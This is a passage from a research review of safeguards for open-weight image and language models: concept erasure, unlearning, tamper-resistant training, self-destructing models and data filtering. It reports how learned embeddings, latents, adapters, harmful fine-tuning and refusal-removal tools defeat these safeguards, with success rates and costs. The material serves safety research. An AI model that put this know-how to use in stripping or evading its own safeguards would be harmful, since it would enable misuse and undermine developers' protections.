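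Weng and colleagues also offer a partial remedy called IRECE, which finds the region of a latent associated with the erased subject and replaces that region with fresh noise. In the hardest latent test, this reduced how often the subject reappeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. But IRECE runs while the model generates a picture, so an operator can leave it out, as they can a content filter.

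### Whether the concept is gone or only avoided

After the concept "dog" is erased, an image generator could fail to draw a dog because it no longer has the information, or because the word "dog" now steers it toward something else. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles.

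One test used learned embeddings. Another gave the model with the concept erased a picture that the original model had started, and checked whether the finished picture showed the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, and how often it recognised unrelated subjects that the model should still be able to draw.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Learned embeddings | Unfinished pictures | Unrelated subjects |
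|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear successful when tested with ordinary prompts, but learned embeddings can still recover most of the concept after UCE or ESD-x. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, was the most resistant in these tests, but it and STEREO also did the most damage to unrelated subjects. At least with these methods, developers who want an edit that is hard to reverse therefore have to accept a worse image generator.

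The replacement images also fit the distinction. As the edit grew stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute for the erased subject. Lu and colleagues expected this if the prompt still steered the model toward the concept but the model could no longer produce it. The two ESD versions produced more varied images, as might happen if the prompt no longer steered the model toward anything specific. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too.

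An erasure method can withstand one way of recovering a concept and fail against another, so a failed attempt at recovery shows only that one approach did not work. A model treated with STEREO withstood learned embeddings but still completed about a fifth of the unfinished pictures. A model treated with the task-vector method also withstood learned embeddings, but it could still fill in a missing part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* recognisably.

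### Probes inside the model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined erased models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. They identified features that responded to a concept in the original model but had weakened in the erased one. They then restored the original responses while the erased model generated pictures, without changing the prompts or weights.

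The researchers planned 78 combinations of six erasure methods and 13 concepts, of which 67 had enough usable cases to test. The concept returned in 40 of these, where a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than when the researchers reintroduced random features. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, and art styles and copyrighted characters or logos returned in 14 of 39. The detector's success rate for nudity ranged from 48% to 77% across the five methods tested.

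The total of 40 is probably too high. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, judged both on the same test scenes, and counted a combination as a success if either worked. One worked in 22 combinations and the other in 37. In a new test on cats erased with UCE, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none in the control group. In a trial on FLUX, a newer image generator, the method succeeded in 11 of 48 cases, compared with 8 of 48 for random features. Some of the pictures the detector counted as successes showed only fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

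It is also unclear how much of the concept was still in the erased models, because the reintroduced responses came from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that these responses could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. The results show that an erased model can often still use information about the concept if it gets that information from elsewhere, and any operator who has the original model has a source of it.

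### The newest methods

Li and colleagues' *Beyond Text Prompts* proposes TICoE, a method that tries to erase a concept thoroughly without harming related concepts. It trains on many descriptions of the concept instead of one word, and uses sample pictures at several scales to separate the concept from things that look similar. After TICoE erased "gun", the model still scored 92% on cameras, almost the same as the unedited model. Guns appeared in none of the pictures from ordinary prompts, and in 2% and 4% of those from two types of adversarial prompt. With ESD, the figures were 2%, 20% and 47%.

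These results clearly improve on those of older methods, but the main experiments use text prompts. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Receler also withstood adversarial prompts but failed on embeddings and latents, so these figures give little indication of how TICoE would perform on those inputs.

In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed the latent problem by training the model on pairs of pictures that differ mainly in the unwanted concept, such as a nude figure and the same figure in clothes. The model learns to turn a noisy version of the first picture into the second, both with a prompt and with an empty one. Training with the empty prompt was essential, because without it an attack called TINA+, which uses inverted latents and no text, still recovered Van Gogh's style 66% of the time.

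The team compared VisualErase with older methods under TINA+ and six attacks based on prompts or embeddings. The table gives the success rate of TINA+.

| Model | Van Gogh's style | Taylor Swift's face | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.0% | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 60.0% | 96.0% | 39.0% |
| STEREO | 46.0% | 94.0% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 6.0% | 0.0% |

Against eight older methods of erasing nudity, TINA+ succeeded between 39.0% and 47.5% of the time, about as often as with no erasure. VisualErase also held the other six attacks to success rates of 8% or less, and Xiang and colleagues attribute several of the remaining successes to mistakes by the face detector. General picture quality fell slightly. After nudity erasure, FID rose from 14.0 to 15.5, but pictures matched their captions as well as before.

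The evidence is still narrow. It covers one style, one celebrity and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some researchers helped develop both TINA+ and the defence against it. The quality measures use COCO captions, which Li and colleagues consider too distant from the erased concepts to reveal damage to related concepts. None of the seven attacks changes the model's weights, so the results do not cover an operator who trains the model further or adds an adapter.

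### Unerased copies, further training and adapters

Stable Diffusion 1.4, which most of these studies edit, remains available in its original form. Xiang and colleagues used public, unerased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to create their training pictures. An operator who wants an erased concept can use the original model instead of attacking the edited one.

Erasure can therefore achieve more when a developer applies it to a new model and never publishes the unedited weights. The operator would then have to restore the concept or use an older generator. Erasure protects against the use of an older generator only to the extent that the older one produces worse images.

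Erased concepts appear easy to restore. According to Weng and colleagues, Naveen George and co-authors found in 2025 that fine-tuning on a few samples revives them. Shi and colleagues cite a similar 2025 result from Ping Liu and Chi Zhang. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly break the link between words and pictures and leave much of the visual knowledge in place.

Even if a concept were completely removed, an operator could teach it to the model again. People routinely teach image generators new subjects, such as their own pets, from a few pictures, and an operator could restore an erased face the same way. A broad concept like nudity may take more pictures and computing to restore. The published tests of TICoE and VisualErase do not measure how much of either is needed, although that would be the most useful figure for judging erasure in an open-weight model.

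Adapters reduce the effort further, because once one person shares an adapter that restores a concept, others can use it without the training pictures or the skill to make one.

People who can only type prompts into an operator's service have fewer ways around the erasure, because they cannot load an adapter, supply an embedding or choose a starting latent. The protection is still incomplete. In Receler's test with adversarial prompts, which applies to such a service, the erased subject appeared in 14.8% of pictures, compared with 95.0% for the unedited model.

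## Unlearning and tamper resistance in language models

Unlearning is the language-model counterpart of concept erasure. It changes a trained model so that the model loses, or seems to lose, chosen knowledge. A developer might use it to remove advanced virology while keeping the model's other knowledge of biology. If this worked fully, an operator who removed the model's refusals would still not get the dangerous knowledge.

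Other methods are designed to make a safeguard hard to undo by further training, a property called tamper resistance. Developers have to apply both kinds of protection before they publish the weights.

### Scrambling activations with RMU

A common unlearning method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It changes a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. The developer collects a forget set of texts on the dangerous subject and a retain set of texts on material the model should still handle as well as before.

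RMU then trains the model to push its activations on the forget set towards a random target and to hold its activations on the retain set where they were. Let h_old and h_new be the activations of the original and the edited model at one layer, x_f a text from the forget set, x_r a text from the retain set, u a random direction and c a large constant. Training makes this total as small as possible:

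forget loss = ‖h_new(x_f) − c·u‖²

retain loss = ‖h_new(x_r) − h_old(x_r)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The factor α sets how heavily the retain loss counts in the total. Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, a dangerous passage produced (2, 1), and the random target were (6, −8). The forget loss would start at (2 − 6)² + (1 + 8)² = 97, and training would reduce it by moving the activations towards the target. If the same change to the weights shifted a harmless passage's activations from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1), the retain loss would be 0.25. With α = 100, this would add 25 to the total loss, so training favours changes that scramble the activations for dangerous passages and barely move those for harmless ones. The later layers then receive meaningless numbers whenever the dangerous subject comes up, so the model answers questions about it badly.

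Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested an earlier version called CUT, which pushes activations towards those of a novice in the subject instead of a random target. They took their forget sets from biology papers and from cybersecurity documents on GitHub, and their retain set from Wikipedia. They measured the result with WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions they wrote on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions cover knowledge close to the most dangerous material but not the material itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

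CUT lowered the biology score of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The larger Yi-34B's MMLU score fell more, from 72.9% to 69.0%. As with concept erasure, the unintended losses were largest in subjects close to the target. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which defenders also need.

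Newer methods improve on these scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method gave two models lower WMDP scores than RMU did, and slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Circuit breaking

While RMU removes a subject, circuit breaking applies a similar idea to harmful answers on any subject. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training leaves the internal processes behind a harmful answer intact, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still trigger them. Their method disrupts those processes once the model starts to write such an answer.

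They also dropped RMU's random target, which needed a lot of tuning. Their method makes the new activations for harmful text as unrelated as possible to the old ones, using cosine similarity, the measure in Stable Diffusion's safety checker:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

The rerouting loss starts at 1, because the two sets of activations are identical before training. It reaches 0 when they are at right angles, and the maximum in the formula stops training from pushing them further apart. A retain loss again protects the model's handling of ordinary text. Only the rerouting loss counts at the start of training, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

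Zou and colleagues ran ten tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, nine of which used an attack. The average share of harmful requests it fulfilled fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and its score for conversation hardly changed. The attacks altered the model's input or its activations while it ran. None of them trained the model further, which an operator with the weights can do.

### How fast unlearned knowledge returns

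Li and colleagues believed that CUT did more than hide knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the edited model's activations, but the classifiers did little better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would extract the answers to two WMDP questions. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but failed against the edited version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. However, these tests, like those of circuit breaking, did not change the model's weights. Li and colleagues had proposed unlearning mainly for closed models, whose users have no access to the weights.

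In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had undergone different kinds of unlearning. They counted the training steps (updates of the weights, each after a small batch of examples) until each version scored above 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

At the fastest of five training speeds, the RMU version went from 25.9% to over 60% in an average of 23 steps. A version treated with circuit breaking started at 25.1% and also took 23 steps. The unaltered Llama started at 48.2% and took 10 steps, so unlearning added about 13 steps to the attack.

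Unlearning probably left most of the knowledge in the weights, since such brief training would hardly have been enough to teach it again. CUT updates only three layers, and RMU disturbs activations in what *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls a "localized window" of layers. The rest of the network still holds what it learned, and retraining only has to restore access to it. By contrast, a model trained on filtered data, which had never seen most of the material, needed 126 steps even though it started at 40.8%.

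These comparisons are rough. The filtered model was built on a different base model, and some of the improvement is unrelated to unlearning, since the unaltered Llama also gained 12 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions test only whether a model can recognise a right answer. Even so, after a few dozen steps the edited models scored higher than Llama had before editing.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

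Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 based on distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. It has three stages:

1. The developer applies an unlearning method to the original model.
2. The developer creates a fresh model with random weights.
3. Both models process the same texts, and training adjusts the fresh model until its predictions match those of the unlearned one.

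The fresh model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that remains in the old weights but no longer affects those outputs. An operator who later fine-tunes the fresh model should therefore have to teach it the dangerous subject instead of recovering hidden knowledge of it.

This takes far more compute than unlearning alone, because the fresh model has to learn everything else from scratch. Lee and colleagues also proposed a version that needs less compute, which starts from the unlearned model's own weights with random noise added. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but requires more training to repair the rest. Distillation also depends on the unlearning stage, since the fresh model will copy any dangerous knowledge that still shows in the unlearned model's predictions.

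### Simulating the attack with TAR and Booster

Tamper-resistant training treats fine-tuning itself as the attack. The best-known method, TAR, comes from Tamirisa and colleagues. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, summarise its aim as making the model do badly on harmful data even after one or more steps of fine-tuning. Each round of TAR has four steps:

1. The training program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
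2. It measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. It calculates how to change the original weights so that the same attack would have achieved less.
4. It updates the original and discards the copy.

If θ stands for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after the simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

harmfulness of A(θ) + λ × retain loss of θ

The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Without the retain loss, the easiest solution would be a model too damaged to learn anything.

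Booster, a related method by Huang and colleagues, looks for weights at which a step of fine-tuning on harmful data changes the model less than it otherwise would.

### Longer simulated attacks

TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update to the model. This limits how long each simulated attack can be, although a real attacker can train for as long as they like. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) reduces the computation needed with a method called PATCHER.

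PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for many steps and records the total change in its weights, the attack vector δ. It then trains the original to give safe answers both with and without that change:

defence loss = α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

Here L measures how far the model's answers are from safe ones. Using the same attack vector δ for many updates reduces the number of attack steps needed. For example, if a developer wants 1,000 updates and each simulated attack takes 100 steps, running a new attack for every update would take 100,000 steps. Using each attack vector for 50 updates would reduce that to 2,000.

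The paper also gives a theoretical reason for simulating longer attacks. TAR and PATCHER both have to estimate which change to the weights would best protect the model after the real attack. If the real attack lasts T_real steps and the simulated one T_sim, the error in that estimate is at most roughly

η × [M₁ × T_real + M₂ × G × (T_real − T_sim)]

where η is the size of each training step and M₁, M₂ and G are constants that depend on the model and data. Lengthening the simulated attack shrinks the second part, which disappears when the two attacks are equally long. The first part remains and grows with the real attack. The derivation also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the same data as the attacker, which a developer cannot arrange.

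The main experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows how often it fulfilled the harmful requests in one benchmark after an attacker fine-tuned all its weights on one of three harmful datasets.

| Attacker's data | Ordinary safety training | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 56.0% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Set B | 70.4% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Set C | 76.1% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

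PATCHER did best in every row, but its advantage depended heavily on the attacker's data. The paper's headline result, a 67.5% reduction compared with the next best method, comes from set A. On set C the reduction was about 6%. The next best method on set A was ordinary safety training, so TAR and Booster gave no protection there.

### Models that break when trained for harm

TAR and PATCHER try to keep a model safe after an attack. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which instead makes an attack ruin the model.

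Fine-tuning relies on gradients. A gradient contains one number per weight, showing how the model's error on a task would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. In an ordinary model, the gradients of harmful and useful tasks are hard to tell apart, so an attacker can train the model on harmful tasks without making it less capable.

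SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposite directions. If g_a is the gradient for harmful tasks and g_b the gradient for useful ones, it minimises

self-destruct loss = cos(g_a, g_b)

which is lowest, at −1, when they are exactly opposed. In a model with two weights, g_a might be (1, 0) and g_b (−1, 0). An attacker who lowers the first weight by 0.1 reduces the error on harmful tasks by about 0.1 and increases the error on useful tasks by the same amount.

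The full method adds two more terms. One makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps it stable during training. Wang and colleagues used 4,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 training steps. The self-destruct term roughly tripled the training time.

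The protected version of Llama 2 7B was almost as capable as the original and learned legitimate tasks about as well. The next table shows how both versions scored after Wang and colleagues attacked them with kinds of harmful material that were not used in SEAM's training. Harmfulness is the average score a classifier gives the model's answers, and ability is the average score on four general tests.

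| Strength of attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The original model became harmful and stayed capable, while the SEAM version lost ability as the attacks grew stronger and scored close to chance on some tests at the highest strength. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack in the table barely succeeded against the SEAM version, though it left that version much less harmful than the original.

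Wang and colleagues also report that a ruined model is extremely hard to repair, but an attacker can instead start again from the downloaded file with different settings. SEAM's protection therefore depends on whether it can resist the best attack someone eventually finds. SEAM withstood several attacks that Wang and colleagues adapted to it. They did not test very large models, and they leave for future work attacks designed to learn one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities.

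Chen and colleagues' SDD is a simpler method with the same goal. It trains a model to answer harmful questions with good but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. Harmful fine-tuning has to make those good answers less likely, which is supposed to lower the model's general quality as well.

### TamperBench

Developers of these defences have mostly tested their own work, each with different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, KDD 2026) compares many of the defences under the same conditions.

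The study covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences built in. The researchers tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Six were harmful fine-tuning, two were harmless fine-tuning that can weaken safeguards by accident, and one altered the model's internal representations while it ran. An automated search tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, much as a determined attacker might.

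StrongREJECT scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without this limit, the search could select models that complied with every request but were no longer useful. In one case, Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

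At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models. The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Smaller trials with larger models produced similar results, with scores of up to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

The defended models did little better. TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR version scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applies to each model's own starting score, so the attacked TAR model was slightly less harmful but also much less capable than the undefended one, and some of its apparent safety may reflect poorer answers.

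Circuit breaking made no clear difference to harmfulness after tampering, despite its strong results against attacks that don't change the weights. CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reduced average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. This would help a company that accidentally weakens its model's safeguards while adapting the model to its own documents. Under deliberate attacks, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL.

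Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the original papers' recommended settings. Average harmfulness with Booster, CRL, SDD and a fourth method was within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the three models. Two other methods reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and harmfulness after the attacks still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the others.

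Some defences work better against a weaker attack. In one test, the attacker could train for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, and the researchers tuned the defences specifically against this attack. Booster then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, scores stayed at 0.82 or higher with every defence and setting. The weaker attack resembles an operator fine-tuning a model on data that happens to contain some harmful examples, so Booster may help in such accidental cases even though it fails against deliberate attacks.

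TamperBench examined only defences that make a model refuse, not those that keep it ignorant of a subject. It did not test SEAM, and SDD's poor results do not settle whether SEAM would fail too, because the two methods train the model differently. Most of the models it tested were small. Its scores come from StrongREJECT, which rates how convincing an answer is, not whether its instructions would work. The scores therefore measure the loss of safeguards better than the danger that follows. Some developers now try to assess that danger by fine-tuning their own models for harmful uses before release.

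### Thousands of steps claimed, hundreds found

Developers of tamper-resistant training often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. According to a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and co-authors, independent testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

Rosati and colleagues' retraining tests help explain the difference. At the slowest of their five training speeds, TAR's version of Llama scored only 31% on the biology questions after 510 steps, barely above its starting score of 29%. At the other four speeds, it passed 60% after 66 to 126 steps. A developer who tested only at the slowest speed could honestly report strong resistance, but attackers can choose any speed. All ten earlier defences they tested failed once they varied the speed.

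Step counts also don't fully measure how much computation an attack needs. A step takes longer on a larger model or with more examples in each batch, and failed attempts to find the right settings add to the total. Hossain and colleagues' searches took up to 40 attempts for each model and attack. Even so, a few hundred steps on a model with 8 billion parameters take little computation compared with training such a model from scratch.

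### A theoretical limit

Rosati and colleagues then asked whether any defence that works by slowing down training could provide a guarantee. The speed of training depends on how sharply the error curves as the weights change. Where the curve is sharp, a large step overshoots, so training has to use smaller steps. If L is the maximum curvature, d the distance between the starting weights and the best ones, and ε the error that the attacker will accept, the best standard methods are guaranteed to finish in about

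√(2 × L × d² ÷ ε)

steps under favourable conditions. Multiplying L by 100 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 10.

The researchers' defence, SpecDef, applies this principle by rescaling some of a model's weights to make L very large. It also adds layers that compensate, so the model's outputs stay practically the same. Any training step small enough to be stable is then too small to have an effect. Applying SpecDef to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds. When the defence was strong enough, every ordinary fine-tuning attempt in the main tests ruined the model instead of restoring the harmful behaviour.

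The researchers also tested SpecDef on an image generator, which gives a rare measurement of how well concept erasure survives retraining. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had undergone ESD, the erasure method that steers a model away from a concept, produced nudity in 32 of 205 pictures. After the researchers trained an adapter to restore nudity, the number rose to about 119. With IMMA, an earlier defence, the number after retraining was about 62, and with SpecDef it was zero.

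SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including legitimate fine-tuning, which is a serious drawback for an open-weight model. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows how it works can undo it by making the model larger. The required size grows far more slowly than the strength of the defence. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, the model had to be made about 4 times as large at one strength and about 10 times as large when the defence was 100 times stronger. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes, which a gaming computer can still handle.

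Under standard assumptions about how neural networks behave, the proof applies to every defence that relies only on slowing down harmful training. It does not apply if the model never had the knowledge, because the attacker would then have to supply it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that guarantees may require other tools, such as encryption or hardware that checks what is running on it. Resistance to fine-tuning also does not protect against tampering that involves no training.

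### Whether raising the cost is enough

An imperfect defence can still stop people who lack the skill or money to get past it. Rosati and colleagues accept that this is true of what they call low-skilled and low-resourced attackers, but not of governments that want weapons. Removing a model's safeguards currently costs almost nothing, as the Financial Times found with Llama 3.3. If it took weeks of work and thousands of dollars of computing, many hobbyists and petty criminals could no longer do it themselves.

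People who want a model without its safeguards may not have to remove them themselves. Hossain and colleagues point out that people redistribute open-weight models without oversight, so once one person uploads an altered copy, everyone else only has to download it. By Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's own figures, models altered with his refusal-removal tool have averaged about 3,700 downloads each. At that average, even a removal that cost $10,000 would come to less than $3 per download.

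This reply is strongest for popular models, and it assumes that someone who can pay for the removal also wants to publish the result. Many people who share altered models today may do so because altering them takes an evening and costs almost nothing. A criminal group that had spent heavily on removing a safeguard might prefer to keep the model private or sell access to it, and a government would have little reason to publish it.

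Making safeguards harder to remove can also delay misuse. If removing them from a new model took three months, instead of the 90 minutes Weidmann claims for Gemma 4, defenders would have three months to use the model before attackers could use it without restrictions. Open models in general would also have advanced by the time the altered copy appeared. Attackers would have to repeat the work for each new model.

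The value of a given level of resistance therefore depends less on the average attacker than on the best-equipped person willing to share an altered copy. Nobody has measured how much such people would spend. With current defences the amount matters little, because almost anyone with the skill to run a few hundred training steps on a small model can afford to do so.

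## Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. The weights then contain little dangerous knowledge to recover, so an operator who wants it has to find suitable texts and teach the model. Knowledge removed after training, through unlearning, usually returns after a short period of retraining.

Only the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and only before training a new model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported filtering some harmful content or looking into doing so, but AISI notes that the details of their methods and results are not public. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. AISI's safeguards researchers, some of whom worked on the best-known study of filtering, consider data curation and audits with full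 access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open models.

### Filtering whole documents

In that study, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model ignorant of the biology behind the WMDP questions, the harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge that unlearning researchers also use. Their filter has two stages:

1. **Keyword blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A program searched all the training data for these terms and flagged every document that contained at least two.
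2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and estimated the probability that it contained the unwanted knowledge. If the probability was above a threshold, the program removed the document.

The second stage, a classifier, is meant to keep documents such as a news report about a hospital infection, which could contain two of the listed terms. The keyword search takes very little computing and cleared about 92% of the documents, so the classifier had to process only the other 8%. This added 0.83% to the computing needed to train a model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, NVIDIA chips widely used for AI.

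The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and scientific material. One model trained on the unfiltered data. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the first part and 9.4% from the second. The "weak" filter also used only the blocklist on the first part, but added the classifier for the second and removed 5.0% of its documents.

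Multiple-choice scores can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, which never showed the model the options together and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. On multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

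### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on sensitive biology texts for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as earlier defences had.

Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the sensitive topics. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. Tools that remove refusals should not restore it either, since the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

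The 10,000-step figure applies to the attacks in this study, which acknowledges that other attacks would probably work better. The filtered model lasted only 126 steps in Rosati and colleagues' retraining tests, though those tests used the ordinary multiple-choice questions, which are easier to answer by guessing.

The team also tested whether teaching the model false information would work better than filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the sensitive documents with errors and added the results to the training data. This barely slowed later fine-tuning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

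### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking complemented filtering because it disrupted the models' handling of the filtered subject even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by such a prompt.

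This weakness matters more as operators connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person could find the same information by searching without it. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding a technical paper or combining several, since a capable model could help with both.

Filtering also seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing unwanted behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model needs no specialist knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, data filtering cannot replace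 refusal training.

### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents is imprecise. If a long article about farming contains two sentences on a disease, the developer has to either discard the whole article or keep the sentences. Models can learn even from small fragments. GPT-2 picked up some basic French, although OpenAI trained it on English documents that contained only scattered bits of French.

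Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while preserving biology. They tested two versions:

- **Loss masking** leaves medical tokens in the text as context, but the model receives no training in predicting them.
- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

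Both versions need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma 2 that responded to medical text. They used these features to label a sample of documents, then trained a much smaller classifier to label the rest. The classifier's F1 score on web documents was 89%.

They measured the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and the slowdown compares how much computing two models need to reach the same loss on medical text:

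slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. An unfiltered model would need no more than one hour of training to predict medical text as well as a model trained for 7,000 hours with token removal, and about 233 hours to match one trained for 7,000 hours with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

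The filtered models also scored close to chance on questions from two sets of medical exams. They often answered ordinary health questions with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other subjects.

The 7,000-fold slowdown describes the model before anyone tampers with it, and doesn't mean that the protection is 7,000 times harder to undo. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, using the fastest settings for attacking each one, until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. Token removal required 13 times as much text as RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. Loss masking required 3 times as much and document filtering only 1.5 times as much. The figure for document filtering is far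 below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the subject, baseline and measure were all different.

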